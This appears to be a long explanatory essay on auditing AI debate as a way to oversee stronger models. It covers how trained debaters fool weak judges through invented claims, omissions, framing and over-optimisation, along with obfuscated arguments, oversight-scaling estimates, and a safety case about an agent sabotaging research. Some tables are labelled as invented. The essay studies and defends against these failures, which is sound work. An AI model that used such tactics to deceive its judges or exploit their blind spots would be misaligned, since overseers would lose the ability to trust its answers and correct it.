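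Repetition is a warning sign because it makes a speech longer without adding anything, and some judges reward length. An auditor could borrow a test from *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), in which one model tried to persuade another. The researchers replaced the persuader's reasoning with a single concluding sentence, repeated until it filled the same length, to separate the effect of length from the effect of the reasoning. If the repeated sentence moves a judge nearly as much as the real reasoning does, a debater has little reason to look for more evidence. Quality did matter in that study, since a different model's reasoning on the same question worked much worse than the original.

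For debates with quotations, an auditor can log four quantities:

- verified quoted words per speech
- the share of quotations that fail verification
- the share of quoted words in a later speech that the same debater has already used
- each of these separately for correct and incorrect sides

Comparing how much debaters quote on the correct and incorrect sides matters most. If quoting rises only on the correct side, the debaters are probably finding better evidence, but if it rises equally on both, the judge may just be seeing more text.

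Mathematical debates have no story to quote, but a program can still count some of the false claims. In the 2026 runs by Kenton and colleagues, the critics that faced a weakened judge attributed statements to the proposer that were not in its solution. A text search would find any that the critic presented as direct quotations. In programming debates, a program can run each counterexample the critic offers and count how many make the solution fail.

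Counts of evidence use don't measure honesty. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026), the number of checkable claims a persuader made predicted its effect better than the number of accurate claims did, which suggests that making more claims persuades people whether or not the claims are true. A debater can also quote a story accurately and at length while leaving out the one sentence that would settle the question. A rise in evidence use is reassuring if judge accuracy rises too, but otherwise it isn't very informative.

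### Rewriting in a plain style

An auditor can find out how much of a debater's success depends on presentation by removing the presentation and having the debate judged again. No published debate experiment appears to have done this, although researchers in related fields have used similar designs.

*Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) is the closest study. It examines models that decide what remedy to offer a customer who complains. The researchers took 500 complaints, each in 36 versions that express the same grievance in the manner of different people, and had GPT-4o-mini rewrite all 18,000 in one plain, polite, chronological style. They told it to keep every fact, claim and request, including its strength and certainty. They measured arbitrariness as the average difference in outcome between versions of the same complaint. If this difference shrinks after rewriting, the original differences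 came partly from style.

In a debate version, the auditor could take every debate that the judge got wrong and an equal number that it got right. A separate model would rewrite each speech by itself, without seeing the opposing speech, the story or the answer key, so that it cannot favour the truth. It would keep all claims, quotations, numbers and verification marks, and remove formatting, emphatic adjectives, attacks on the opponent and repeated conclusions. The original judge would then read the rewritten debates.

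Rewording will change the verdict in some close debates by chance, so the design needs a control rewrite that changes the wording but keeps the original tone and formatting. If the plain version corrects 9 wrong verdicts and the control corrects 4, style probably accounts for about 5 of the 9. The test also includes debates that the judge originally got right. If plain rewriting overturns many of those verdicts, it may be damaging good arguments.

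Confidence is the hardest thing to classify. "The inspection proves that the wiring was faulty" and "The inspection found a fault in the wiring" differ in both tone and what they claim. The complaints study keeps the writer's certainty. *Who Wrote It Is Not Enough* (2026), which rewrites sentences from peer reviews to conceal whether a person or a model wrote them, goes further in two steps. The first rewrite neutralises style and removes hedges and emphatic adjectives. The second reduces each sentence to a bare statement of fact, 12 to 18 words long, with no recommendation or evaluation. Both rewrites could be applied to a debate. If a win disappears after the first, it depended on surface style. If it disappears only after the second, it probably depended on overclaiming.

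The auditor also has to check that the rewriting worked. *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) had a model remove emotional language from arguments while keeping the stance, style and length similar, then compared emotional intensity to see whether the emotion was gone. A debate auditor would need a similar comparison for style, and another to confirm that no claim was lost. The rewriting is unlikely to separate style from content perfectly, since, as *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) notes, it is difficult to write texts that differ only in how persuasive they are.

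If the rewrite has removed the style and kept the claims, and a debater still wins with the wrong answer, the win must come from content, selection or framing. The warehouse-fire debate from the beginning shows how these differ. The true cause of the fire was a battery charger, and debater B argued that it was the wiring.

Content is the problem when a claim is false, as with B's invented shared circuit. A reader or a program can catch this by checking each claim against the accident report. Selection is the problem when every claim is true but the debater leaves out something decisive. B might cite two failed inspections and omit a later line saying that electricians had replaced the wiring. To test for this, the auditor adds the missing line to the transcript and asks for a new verdict. Framing is the problem when the facts are true and complete but the debater has changed the question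 they are supposed to settle. B might spend the debate proving that the wiring was dangerous, which does not show that the fire began there. Restating the original question just before the verdict, along with what each side would have to prove, may be enough to change the result.

Only invented claims are plainly dishonest. If one debater leaves out an important line of the report, the other has also failed, because it had the same report and could have quoted that line. Substance should matter in a debate, and there is some evidence that it does with model judges. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), model advocates argued legal cases before model judges. In some trials, an advocate faced a copy of itself, and only one of the two had a summary of the arguments from the original case. The summary appeared to help the weaker advocate, GPT-4o, more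 than the stronger one, which suggests that the legal content helped persuade the judges.

### Whether the judge checks claims or repeats them

The judge's reasoning is worth checking too, because a false claim can win only if the judge accepts it. In their study of untrained debaters, Elasky and colleagues used a questionnaire to review judges' written responses, recording, among other things, whether the judge had worked through the problem itself or only cited what the participants had written. For the programming tasks, they reviewed about 20 transcripts for each combination of correct or incorrect answer and correct or incorrect verdict. The verification rates below are for correct verdicts.

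| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy (macro-F1 points) | Verification rate in consultancy | Verification rate in debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

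In the three pairings where debate helped, the judge kept checking after a critic joined. In the other two, the judge checked much less, and the critic was no better than the judge at classifying solutions. Because both problems occurred in the same two pairings, these results can't show which matters more. All five debater models were better at checking solutions than at producing them, so this advantage does not predict where debate will help.

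A judge that appears to check claims can still adopt the critic's mistakes. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, an update from June 2026, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal report that the judge's recall (roughly, the share of answers it classified correctly) for the larger Qwen pairing was 0.875 when the critic was right about the solution and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. The same judge had a verification rate of 98% on code. They suggest that the judge is probably "just rubber stamping" the critic's view.

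The verification rates cover only correct verdicts, which makes the two results easier to reconcile. The rates exclude any debate in which the judge worked through a false objection and then agreed with it. But the drop in recall may exaggerate the judge's deference, because the questions a critic gets wrong are likely to be harder for everyone. The critic and judge also came from the same model family in all of these pairings, so they may make the same mistakes independently.

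Planting errors avoids the problem of unequal difficulty. The auditor takes a correct solution that the judge accepts without seeing any objections, then adds an objection containing a definite false claim, such as a test input with the wrong expected output. A judge that recalculates the output will reject the objection. The auditor also gives the judge true objections to wrong solutions, because otherwise a judge that ignores every critic would pass the test. A judge that accepts true and false objections at similar rates is repeating what it reads. Failing the test is a serious problem, but passing is only weak reassurance because planted errors are probably cruder than the ones a trained debater would find.

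The update also shows how much the comparison condition can matter in a check for manipulation. On mathematics problems, the smaller gpt-oss judge scored about the same after a debate (0.746) as when it saw only the proposer's solution (0.750), so debate looked successful only in comparison with consultancy (0.682). The consultant's extra speeches had persuaded the judge to accept more wrong answers, and the critic in the debate only offset that effect. With the larger Qwen pairing, debate did better than both alternatives, at 0.690 against 0.535 for consultancy and 0.641 for the solution alone.

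### Reading the lost cases

The remaining check is to read debates in which the judge switched away from the right answer, because statistics only cover behaviour that someone has already thought to measure. Researchers found by reading transcripts that some critics praised a solution and then attacked it in the closing speech, and that some proposers wrote comments in the judge's voice. Once a reader has described such a trick, a program can often search the other transcripts for it and show when in training it appeared.

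The cases should be a random sample of the lost ones, since the most striking transcripts are seldom typical. Mixing in some debates that corrected the judge and hiding which checkpoint wrote each one also helps, because a reader who expects manipulation will tend to find it in any confident speech. When the debate is about a story the judge can't see, the reader needs the full text, because someone who knows only what the judge knew can't tell when a debater has selected from it misleadingly.

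A small sample can reveal common tricks but may miss rare ones. If a reader checks 30 lost cases and finds no fabricated evidence, fabrication could still occur in nearly 10% of lost cases (the upper end of a 95% interval).

The errors readers find depend heavily on the task. Elasky and colleagues report that their judges' errors on visual logic puzzles mostly came from adopting the proposer's way of looking at the problem, while on programming problems the judges mostly took shortcuts. A plain rewrite would do little about either error, but asking the judge to solve part of the puzzle before it reads the solution might help with the first.

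Some lost cases come from mistakes in the answer key. Elasky and colleagues ran debates on BigCodeBench, a set of programming tasks, and found so many mismatches between the task descriptions and the tests that they built a corrected version. They dropped several other datasets because the labels were unreliable. Carro and colleagues wrote their own true and false statements without having domain experts verify them, so a few of the people counted as corrupted may have been persuaded of something accurate.

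People reading the transcripts can also be fooled. Because they know the correct answer, the flaw in a losing argument looks more obvious to them than it was to the judge, and on hard material they may still miss a subtle false step. Having two people classify the same transcripts independently at least shows how much the categories depend on the reader.

### A report on one imagined run

Suppose a developer trains debaters on hidden stories and tests them on 400 new questions, using the same fixed judge for the untrained model and the final checkpoint. The numbers in this table are invented.

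| Check | Result | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Judge accuracy in self-play | 280 of 400 right before training (70%), 304 after (76%) | Verdicts improved on average |
| Reversals between the two checkpoints | 52 corrected, 28 corrupted | 10% of the verdicts that were right before training are now wrong |
| Noise baseline: untrained debaters repeat every debate | 12 corrected, 12 corrupted | About 16 of the 28 losses exceed what chance would produce |
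| Judge from another developer | 71% before, 75% after; also wrong on 17 of the 28 lost cases | Up to 11 losses may depend on the training judge |
| Verified quoted words per speech | Up 60% on the correct side and 55% on the incorrect side | Both sides present more evidence |
| Quoted words repeated in the second speech | 20% before, 35% after | Warning sign |
| Plain rewrite of the 28 lost cases | Restores 9 right verdicts; the control rewrite restores 4 | Style explains about 5 losses |
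| False claims accepted by the judge | 10 of 40 by the untrained debater, 18 of 40 by the trained one | The trained debater's false claims may be harder to spot |
| Reading of the 19 losses that survived the plain rewrite | 5 false claims, 8 omitted passages, 3 cases of framing, 3 faulty questions | Omission is the commonest cause |

The accuracy gain holds when the judge changes, so training probably made the debates more useful. The developer should still publish the 28 corrupted verdicts next to the 76%. The five false claims are clear judge hacking, and the trained debater's higher success rate with false claims also suggests it, although 40 claims per checkpoint are too few to be sure. The eight omissions are harder to call manipulation, because in each one the debater on the correct side could have quoted the missing passage but did not.

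The developer shouldn't simply remove the three faulty questions from the test set. The reader found them by examining only the debates that went wrong, and deleting questions from that group alone would automatically raise the final checkpoint's accuracy. The developer needs to check a random sample of the other questions just as carefully, estimate how many are faulty overall, and recompute both checkpoints' accuracy on a set that someone has screened without looking at the verdicts.

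## How to judge whether the result will hold for stronger debaters

A skill–accuracy curve covers only the debaters tested. Extending it to stronger ones is a forecast, so the experimenter should first state how wide the tested range was. In the Arnesen experiment, the final checkpoint was 262 Elo points above the first. In the Khan tournament, selection added only about 70 points to the strongest model before the gains levelled off. Longer training of a more capable model could go well beyond both ranges.

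### A curve that turns

Consider an imaginary training run with four checkpoints. Judge accuracy in self-play follows from the correct-side advantage through the Elo formula.

| Checkpoint | Correct-side rating | Incorrect-side rating | Aggregate rating | Correct-side advantage | Judge accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | −50 | 0 | 100 | 64% |
| 2 | 200 | 0 | 100 | 200 | 76% |
| 3 | 260 | 120 | 190 | 140 | 69% |
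| 4 | 280 | 220 | 250 | 60 | 59% |

Persuasiveness rises at every step. A developer who stops at checkpoint 2 sees accuracy rise by 12 points and no sign of trouble. If both side ratings kept rising at the same pace, checkpoint 3 would have ratings of 350 and 50, an aggregate of 200 and an accuracy of 85%. The actual aggregate is 190, so the forecast is nearly right for persuasiveness but 16 points too high for accuracy.

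The side ratings give the clearest warning that the result may not hold for stronger debaters. Up to checkpoint 2, the correct side gains 150 points and the incorrect side 50. Between checkpoints 2 and 3, the correct side gains 60 and the incorrect side 120. Accuracy at checkpoint 3 is still five points higher than at the start, so a comparison of only those two checkpoints would show an improvement. With 400 test questions, the fall from 76% to 69% is a little over two standard errors and could be mistaken for noise.

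A developer can test a forecast before relying on it by fitting the trend to the earlier checkpoints, writing down what it predicts for the strongest one, and only then measuring that checkpoint. If the prediction is wrong, the developer has no reason to trust the trend for debaters stronger than those tested.

A forecast also assumes that the rules of the debate stay the same. The reading-comprehension results relied on a program that verified quotations, and the best mathematics results relied on a word limit for the critic. If the stronger debaters will work without these restrictions, the curve describes a debate with different rules. The debaters also have to remain opponents, but Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, warn that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge.

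### What limits each side

The imaginary curve bends because different things limit the two sides. In the warehouse-fire debate, the accident report contains a limited number of lines that point to the battery charger. Once the debater on the correct side quotes the best of them and answers the obvious objections, more training adds little. The debater arguing for the wiring depends less on the report. It can keep improving as long as it finds new mistakes the judge will make, and a fixed judge doesn't learn to avoid them.

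This outcome is plausible but not inevitable, because the debater on the correct side also gets better at exposing false claims. Elasky and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues (2022), who found that larger models wrote answers that were harder to criticise but were also better critics. The curve bends down only if answers become harder to criticise faster than critics improve, and no general argument shows which happens faster.

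The developer can at least estimate how much the debater on the correct side could still improve. Michael and colleagues found that even skilled human debaters did not make the best use of the evidence in a story, and concluded that better debaters could raise judge accuracy further. For each checkpoint, a reader with access to the full text could count how often the debater on the correct side quotes the passage that settles the question. A rate of 40% leaves plenty of room for improvement, but a rate of 95% leaves little. Quoting evidence like this does seem to help judges. Liu and colleagues report that people who based their verdicts on physical or concrete evidence tended to be more accurate, although the samples were small and the stories differed in difficulty.

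*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* avoids extrapolation by taking debaters all the way to optimal play in a toy experiment. A weak judge classifies an image after seeing four of its 36 cells. In consultancy, one agent names a class and reveals all four cells, while in debate an opponent chooses some of them. The experimenters vary the optimisation pressure with a quantilizer, a rule that lets an agent choose at random among its better options. Narrowing that set moves the agent from random to optimal play.

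Against a frozen judge, the consultant's own answers became less accurate as optimisation pressure rose, by 3.1% to 22.8% on the six image datasets. With an opponent, accuracy stayed roughly flat up to optimal play, but debate never beat the unoptimised consultant by more than 2.9%. According to the write-up, the opponent seems mainly to limit exploitation of the judge. The result is encouraging, but agents in these experiments could reveal only genuine parts of the image, whereas language models can also invent evidence.

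### Reward over-optimisation

Researchers had studied the same rise and fall in models trained without an opponent. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, optimised models against a "proxy" reward model while scoring the results with a separate "gold" model that stood in for human judgement. The proxy score kept rising, but the gold score rose and then fell. For best-of-N selection, they described the gold score with the formula

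gold score = d(α − βd)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the optimised model has moved from the original. The constant α describes how useful the proxy is at first, and β describes how quickly exploiting it does harm. The score peaks at d = α/(2β). A fifth of the way to the peak, it is only 10% below the straight line that it would follow if β were zero. An experiment that covers a short range can therefore produce an almost straight upward curve shortly before the turn.

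In debate, the judge's verdict is the proxy and the answer key is the gold standard. Having an opponent may change the shape of the curve, so the formula is a reason for caution rather than a way to predict the peak.

The closest parallel in debate research is the 2026 experiment by Kenton and colleagues, where accuracy peaked and then fell without a critic but held steady with one. The researchers say they cannot fully explain why debate kept the judge's performance stable, or why accuracy levelled off below what training on the true labels achieved. Without an explanation, it is hard to predict how long accuracy would hold steady in a longer run or with a stronger model.

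In Wang's runs without a critic, the reward did not help even early in training. The judge already had weaknesses when training started, and the model learned to exploit them. An exploit could be as simple as an arithmetic error. In one solution that the strongest judge accepted, every step was right until the model added 5, 8 and 28 and got 31 instead of 41.

The damage varied greatly with the judge. With a seven-billion-parameter Qwen judge, the smaller model's accuracy stayed at 33%, but with a one-billion-parameter OLMo judge it fell from 33% to 2%. Wang also tested whether measurements made before training could predict how badly three new judges would be fooled, but the test was inconclusive. Developers therefore can't yet tell before training how much optimisation a judge will withstand.

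### Widening the gap between judge and debaters

Engels and colleagues measured how oversight changes with the capability of both parties. They treat oversight as a game between a Guard, which tries to catch bad behaviour, and a Houdini, which tries to get past the Guard. They take each model's general capability from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous chatbots' replies. They also rate each model separately as Guard and as Houdini in each game, and fit a line relating these ratings to general capability. The line may go flat for models too weak to play and for models so strong that extra intelligence brings no further advantage.

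In the debate version, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdini. The debaters argue for three rounds, and the judge can't see the source article. On the TruthfulQA questions, more capable models were better judges, but more capable debaters neither raised the judge's success rate, as they did in the Khan tournament, nor lowered it. The patterns were similar on QuALITY and on the logic problems of PrOntoQA. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, capability made little difference in either role. Engels and colleagues consider it promising that more capable debaters did not change the judge's success rate, since this suggests that a specialised judge could remain effective against extremely persuasive debaters.

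The headline estimate is that oversight has only a 51.7% chance of succeeding in debate when the overseen model is 400 points stronger than the overseer. The chance is 13.5% for the party game Mafia, 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt. Debate looks best partly because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

The weakest and strongest models in the study were 274 points apart, so the estimate for 400 points comes from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. The estimate also allows for nested oversight, in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then checks the next. Every link has to succeed, so the probabilities multiply. Two links that each succeed 72% of the time both succeed only 52% of the time.

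Engels and colleagues also tested debate on only 20 questions from each dataset, so one question changes a pairing's result by five percentage points. They trained no debaters, so the flat line applies to better general-purpose models, not to models optimised against the judge.

### What the theory assumes about the judge

Theorists avoid part of the extrapolation problem by asking whether honesty wins when the debaters play as well as they can. But their proofs rely on assumptions that a stronger debater may violate.

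Most of this work concerns recursive debate. The judge can't check a long argument as a whole, so one debater splits the main claim into smaller claims. The opponent picks one to dispute, the first debater splits that claim, and this repeats until the judge can settle a small claim directly.

Barnes pointed out in 2020 that this process can fail even when the judge makes no mistakes on the small questions. Suppose a debater makes a 100-step argument with one wrong step, and the opponent knows the conclusion is false but can't find the error. If the opponent picks a step at random, there is a 99% chance that the step is correct, in which case the judge rightly approves it and the false conclusion wins. This obfuscated arguments problem matters for stronger debaters because a model may learn to construct such arguments before it learns to find the flaws in them. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated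 Arguments* describes how natural versions of recursive debate run into the problem.

Current experiments might not reveal this problem. In an online comment, Irving, the first author of the 2018 proposal, wrote that later oversight experiments had been too underpowered to detect it. Reading-comprehension debates are especially unlikely to reveal it, because a debater can usually show that a claim is false by quoting the story.

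Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2025) responded with a new protocol in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. The prover splits the claim into parts. The estimator gives a probability that each part is true, rather than locating the flaw, and the prover then chooses an estimate to dispute. This helps only if small errors in the estimates make little difference to the conclusion. For example, if a conclusion depends on 100 independent steps all being true, 99% confidence in each step gives only 37% confidence in the conclusion.

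The protocol therefore requires a stable argument, one whose conclusion does not depend on every part being exactly right. The prover must also know how to answer the smaller claims correctly. The proof covers average accuracy over many questions, so a few false answers could still win. For every dishonest prover, some estimator strategy wins, but that strategy depends on what the prover does, which makes it harder to find through training.

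*How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, from October 2026, offers stronger guarantees for the same class of problems. Suppose a claim holds if most of 99 published papers support it, and the proposer says that 66 of them do. If the claim is false, at most 49 papers support it, so at least 17 of those 66 are misreported. Even a critic that can't tell which ones are misreported has at least a one-in-four chance of finding one by picking from the 66 at random. If the proposer had said that only 50 papers support the claim, one misreported paper could overturn the result, so the critic could object that the argument is too sensitive, and the proposer would lose.

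The protocol measures this sensitivity with a number, ρ, which is about 4 in the first case. In a debate d levels deep, a critic that follows the sampling rule catches a false answer with probability at least 1/ρ^d. With ρ = 4 and three levels, that is 1 in 64, so about 190 repeated debates would give a 95% chance of catching it. Checking every small claim would mean examining 99³, or about 970,000.

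This guarantee holds for each question separately, and honest play is the best strategy for both players whatever the other does. The paper also proves that no protocol can do much better if it uses the judge only to answer small questions. The restriction is severe, though, because ρ equals the number of steps in an argument that needs every step to be correct, and long mathematical proofs are usually like this.

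All these proofs treat the judge as an oracle, whose answers to the small questions are correct by definition. Real judges make mistakes. A dishonest critic could look for a small question that the judge gets wrong and steer the debate towards it, and a dishonest proposer could split its claim so that the debate ends in such questions. Even a very reliable judge is likely to get some of the roughly 970,000 available small questions wrong, and a stronger debater is better at finding them.

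*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* relaxes the assumption by allowing the judge to be wrong about at most a small share of questions, without anyone knowing which ones. The protocol lets the debater attacking a claim change some of the judge's answers, and an argument for the claim has to survive those changes. This favours claims with several independent lines of support. But the judge's error rate measured on ordinary questions may be much lower than on questions a skilled debater would choose.

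Voudouris (2026), in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us*, focuses on the same weakness, arguing that debaters can steer arguments towards the judge's blind spots. He proposes replacing the single judge with a jury, which helps if the jurors make different mistakes. If seven jurors are each right 70% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 87% of the time. But if a debater finds a question on which each juror is right only 40% of the time, the majority is right just 29% of the time, which is worse than a single juror.

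Carro and colleagues tested juries and found gains in accuracy for some but not others. When they combined human judges' verdicts, weighting each by the judge's confidence, group accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Panels of copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were not significantly more accurate with seven members than with three. Discussion raised the accuracy of seven-member panels of different models from 58.3% to 64.3%, but made panels of identical models slightly less accurate. The debaters argued for statements assigned to them in advance, so they could not look for questions that the whole jury would get wrong.

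### What a curve can contribute to a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use in a particular setting. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) outlines one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it. The argument has four main premises, and a skill–accuracy curve is more relevant to some of them than to others.

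| Premise | What a skill–accuracy curve can contribute |
|---|---|
| The agent has become good at the debate game | Evidence of progress against other debaters, but not of how close the agent is to the best possible play |
| Good play implies that the agent is mostly honest | Support on questions with known answers, up to the highest skill tested |
| The agent does not become much less honest after deployment | Nothing, unless the developer repeats the measurement during deployment |
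| The setting can tolerate some errors | An estimate of how often errors occur, but not of how much harm each one does |

The curve matters most for the second premise, especially if it plots proposer accuracy. But accuracy doesn't directly measure honesty. An honest agent can be wrong, and a dishonest one can answer nearly every question correctly and lie about the few that matter. An accuracy of 99% would be little reassurance if the wrong answers included those about the results of the company's safety tests. Kenton and colleagues list the connection between debate training and behaviour such as deception as future work.

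Elasky and colleagues point out that the safety case also depends on assumptions about convergence, exploration and obfuscated arguments. Convergence means that training has settled, and cross-play between checkpoints can help to show this. Exploration means that the model has tried the kinds of behaviour that matter during training. If it never attempts a certain deceptive argument, that argument affects neither its rating nor the judge's accuracy, so the risk doesn't show up in the curve. An ordinary test set will reveal little about obfuscated arguments unless it contains questions designed to provoke them.

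### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The most direct safeguard is to include questions in the debates whose answers are known but hidden, and to track both side ratings during the run. The test set has to be fairly large, because detecting a drop from 76% to 69% with 80% power takes about 630 questions per checkpoint if each checkpoint gets different questions, and fewer if they all get the same ones.

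However, such questions tend to be easier to check than the ones that matter, which helps the debater on the correct side, and a capable model may learn to recognise them. Scores also become less reliable when the same questions are reused. A developer who picks the best of 20 checkpoints by their scores on one set of questions should expect the winning checkpoint's score to be too high, and needs a second set for the final report.

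One sensible stopping rule is to end training when the incorrect side gains more than the correct side over two consecutive intervals, then return to the checkpoint before the first of them. In the imaginary run, the developer would stop at checkpoint 4 and return to checkpoint 2. Requiring two intervals reduces false alarms but wastes some training.

Stopping at the first sign of judge hacking instead would usually have ended training before accuracy on the training samples peaked in Wang's experiments. In 33 of 42 runs, accuracy peaked after the judge had begun to accept 30% of the wrong answers that it rejected at the start. Stopping early would have lost little in those runs, because most of the gain that Wang checked came from the model choosing its favoured answers more often. The loss could be larger in a run where the model really learns.

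Stopping rules are hardest to design when there is no answer key. A developer who waits until cross-play shows that neither player is improving may stop too late. In the imaginary run, the aggregate rating is still rising after accuracy has fallen by 17 points. Finding a good stopping point on mathematics and using the same number of steps elsewhere also looks unreliable, because in Wang's results two pairings with similar capability gaps reached the 30% mark after about 14 and 45 steps.

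Updating the judge addresses the cause of the bend, since a debater can't keep exploiting errors the judge no longer makes. In the image experiment, the researchers also trained the judge on the evidence that agents chose for it. On handwritten digits, the judge reached 95.8% accuracy with a consultant, 92.3% in two-turn debates and 85.2% in four-turn debates, compared with 60.6% for an untrained judge that saw random cells. Training made the judge much harder to fool, even when the consultant had no opponent.

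But this training used the correct labels. Without them, a developer could replace the judge with a stronger model, or train it on other tasks that have labels and hope that the improvement carries over. Size is a poor guide to choosing a stronger model. By the end of training, Wang's judges with seven or eight billion parameters, which came from three model families, accepted between 37% and 85% of the wrong answers they had initially rejected. A developer who changes the judge also has to rerun the tournament, including the earlier checkpoints.

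The last safeguard is to test at larger capability gaps than the one planned for deployment. The developer can keep the debaters fixed and use a series of weaker judges, or restrict one judge's reasoning, as Kenton and colleagues did. If accuracy holds up across several gaps, a moderate step beyond them is less risky. If the correct-side advantage shrinks steadily as the judge gets weaker, the developer can roughly estimate the gap at which it would reach zero.

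These tests can create a large gap only by handicapping the judge, and a handicapped judge differs from a capable judge facing a much more capable debater. A model that has to answer in fifty words makes hurried mistakes, while a careful person facing a far more capable system might follow every step and still miss what the argument leaves out. Kenton and colleagues note that the judge and debaters in their experiment had similar architectures and training, whereas people overseeing a superhuman system might fail in qualitatively different ways. They add that the comparison may be closer if developers use each generation of models to judge the next, which would keep the gap moderate, but errors that the two generations share could pass from one to the other.
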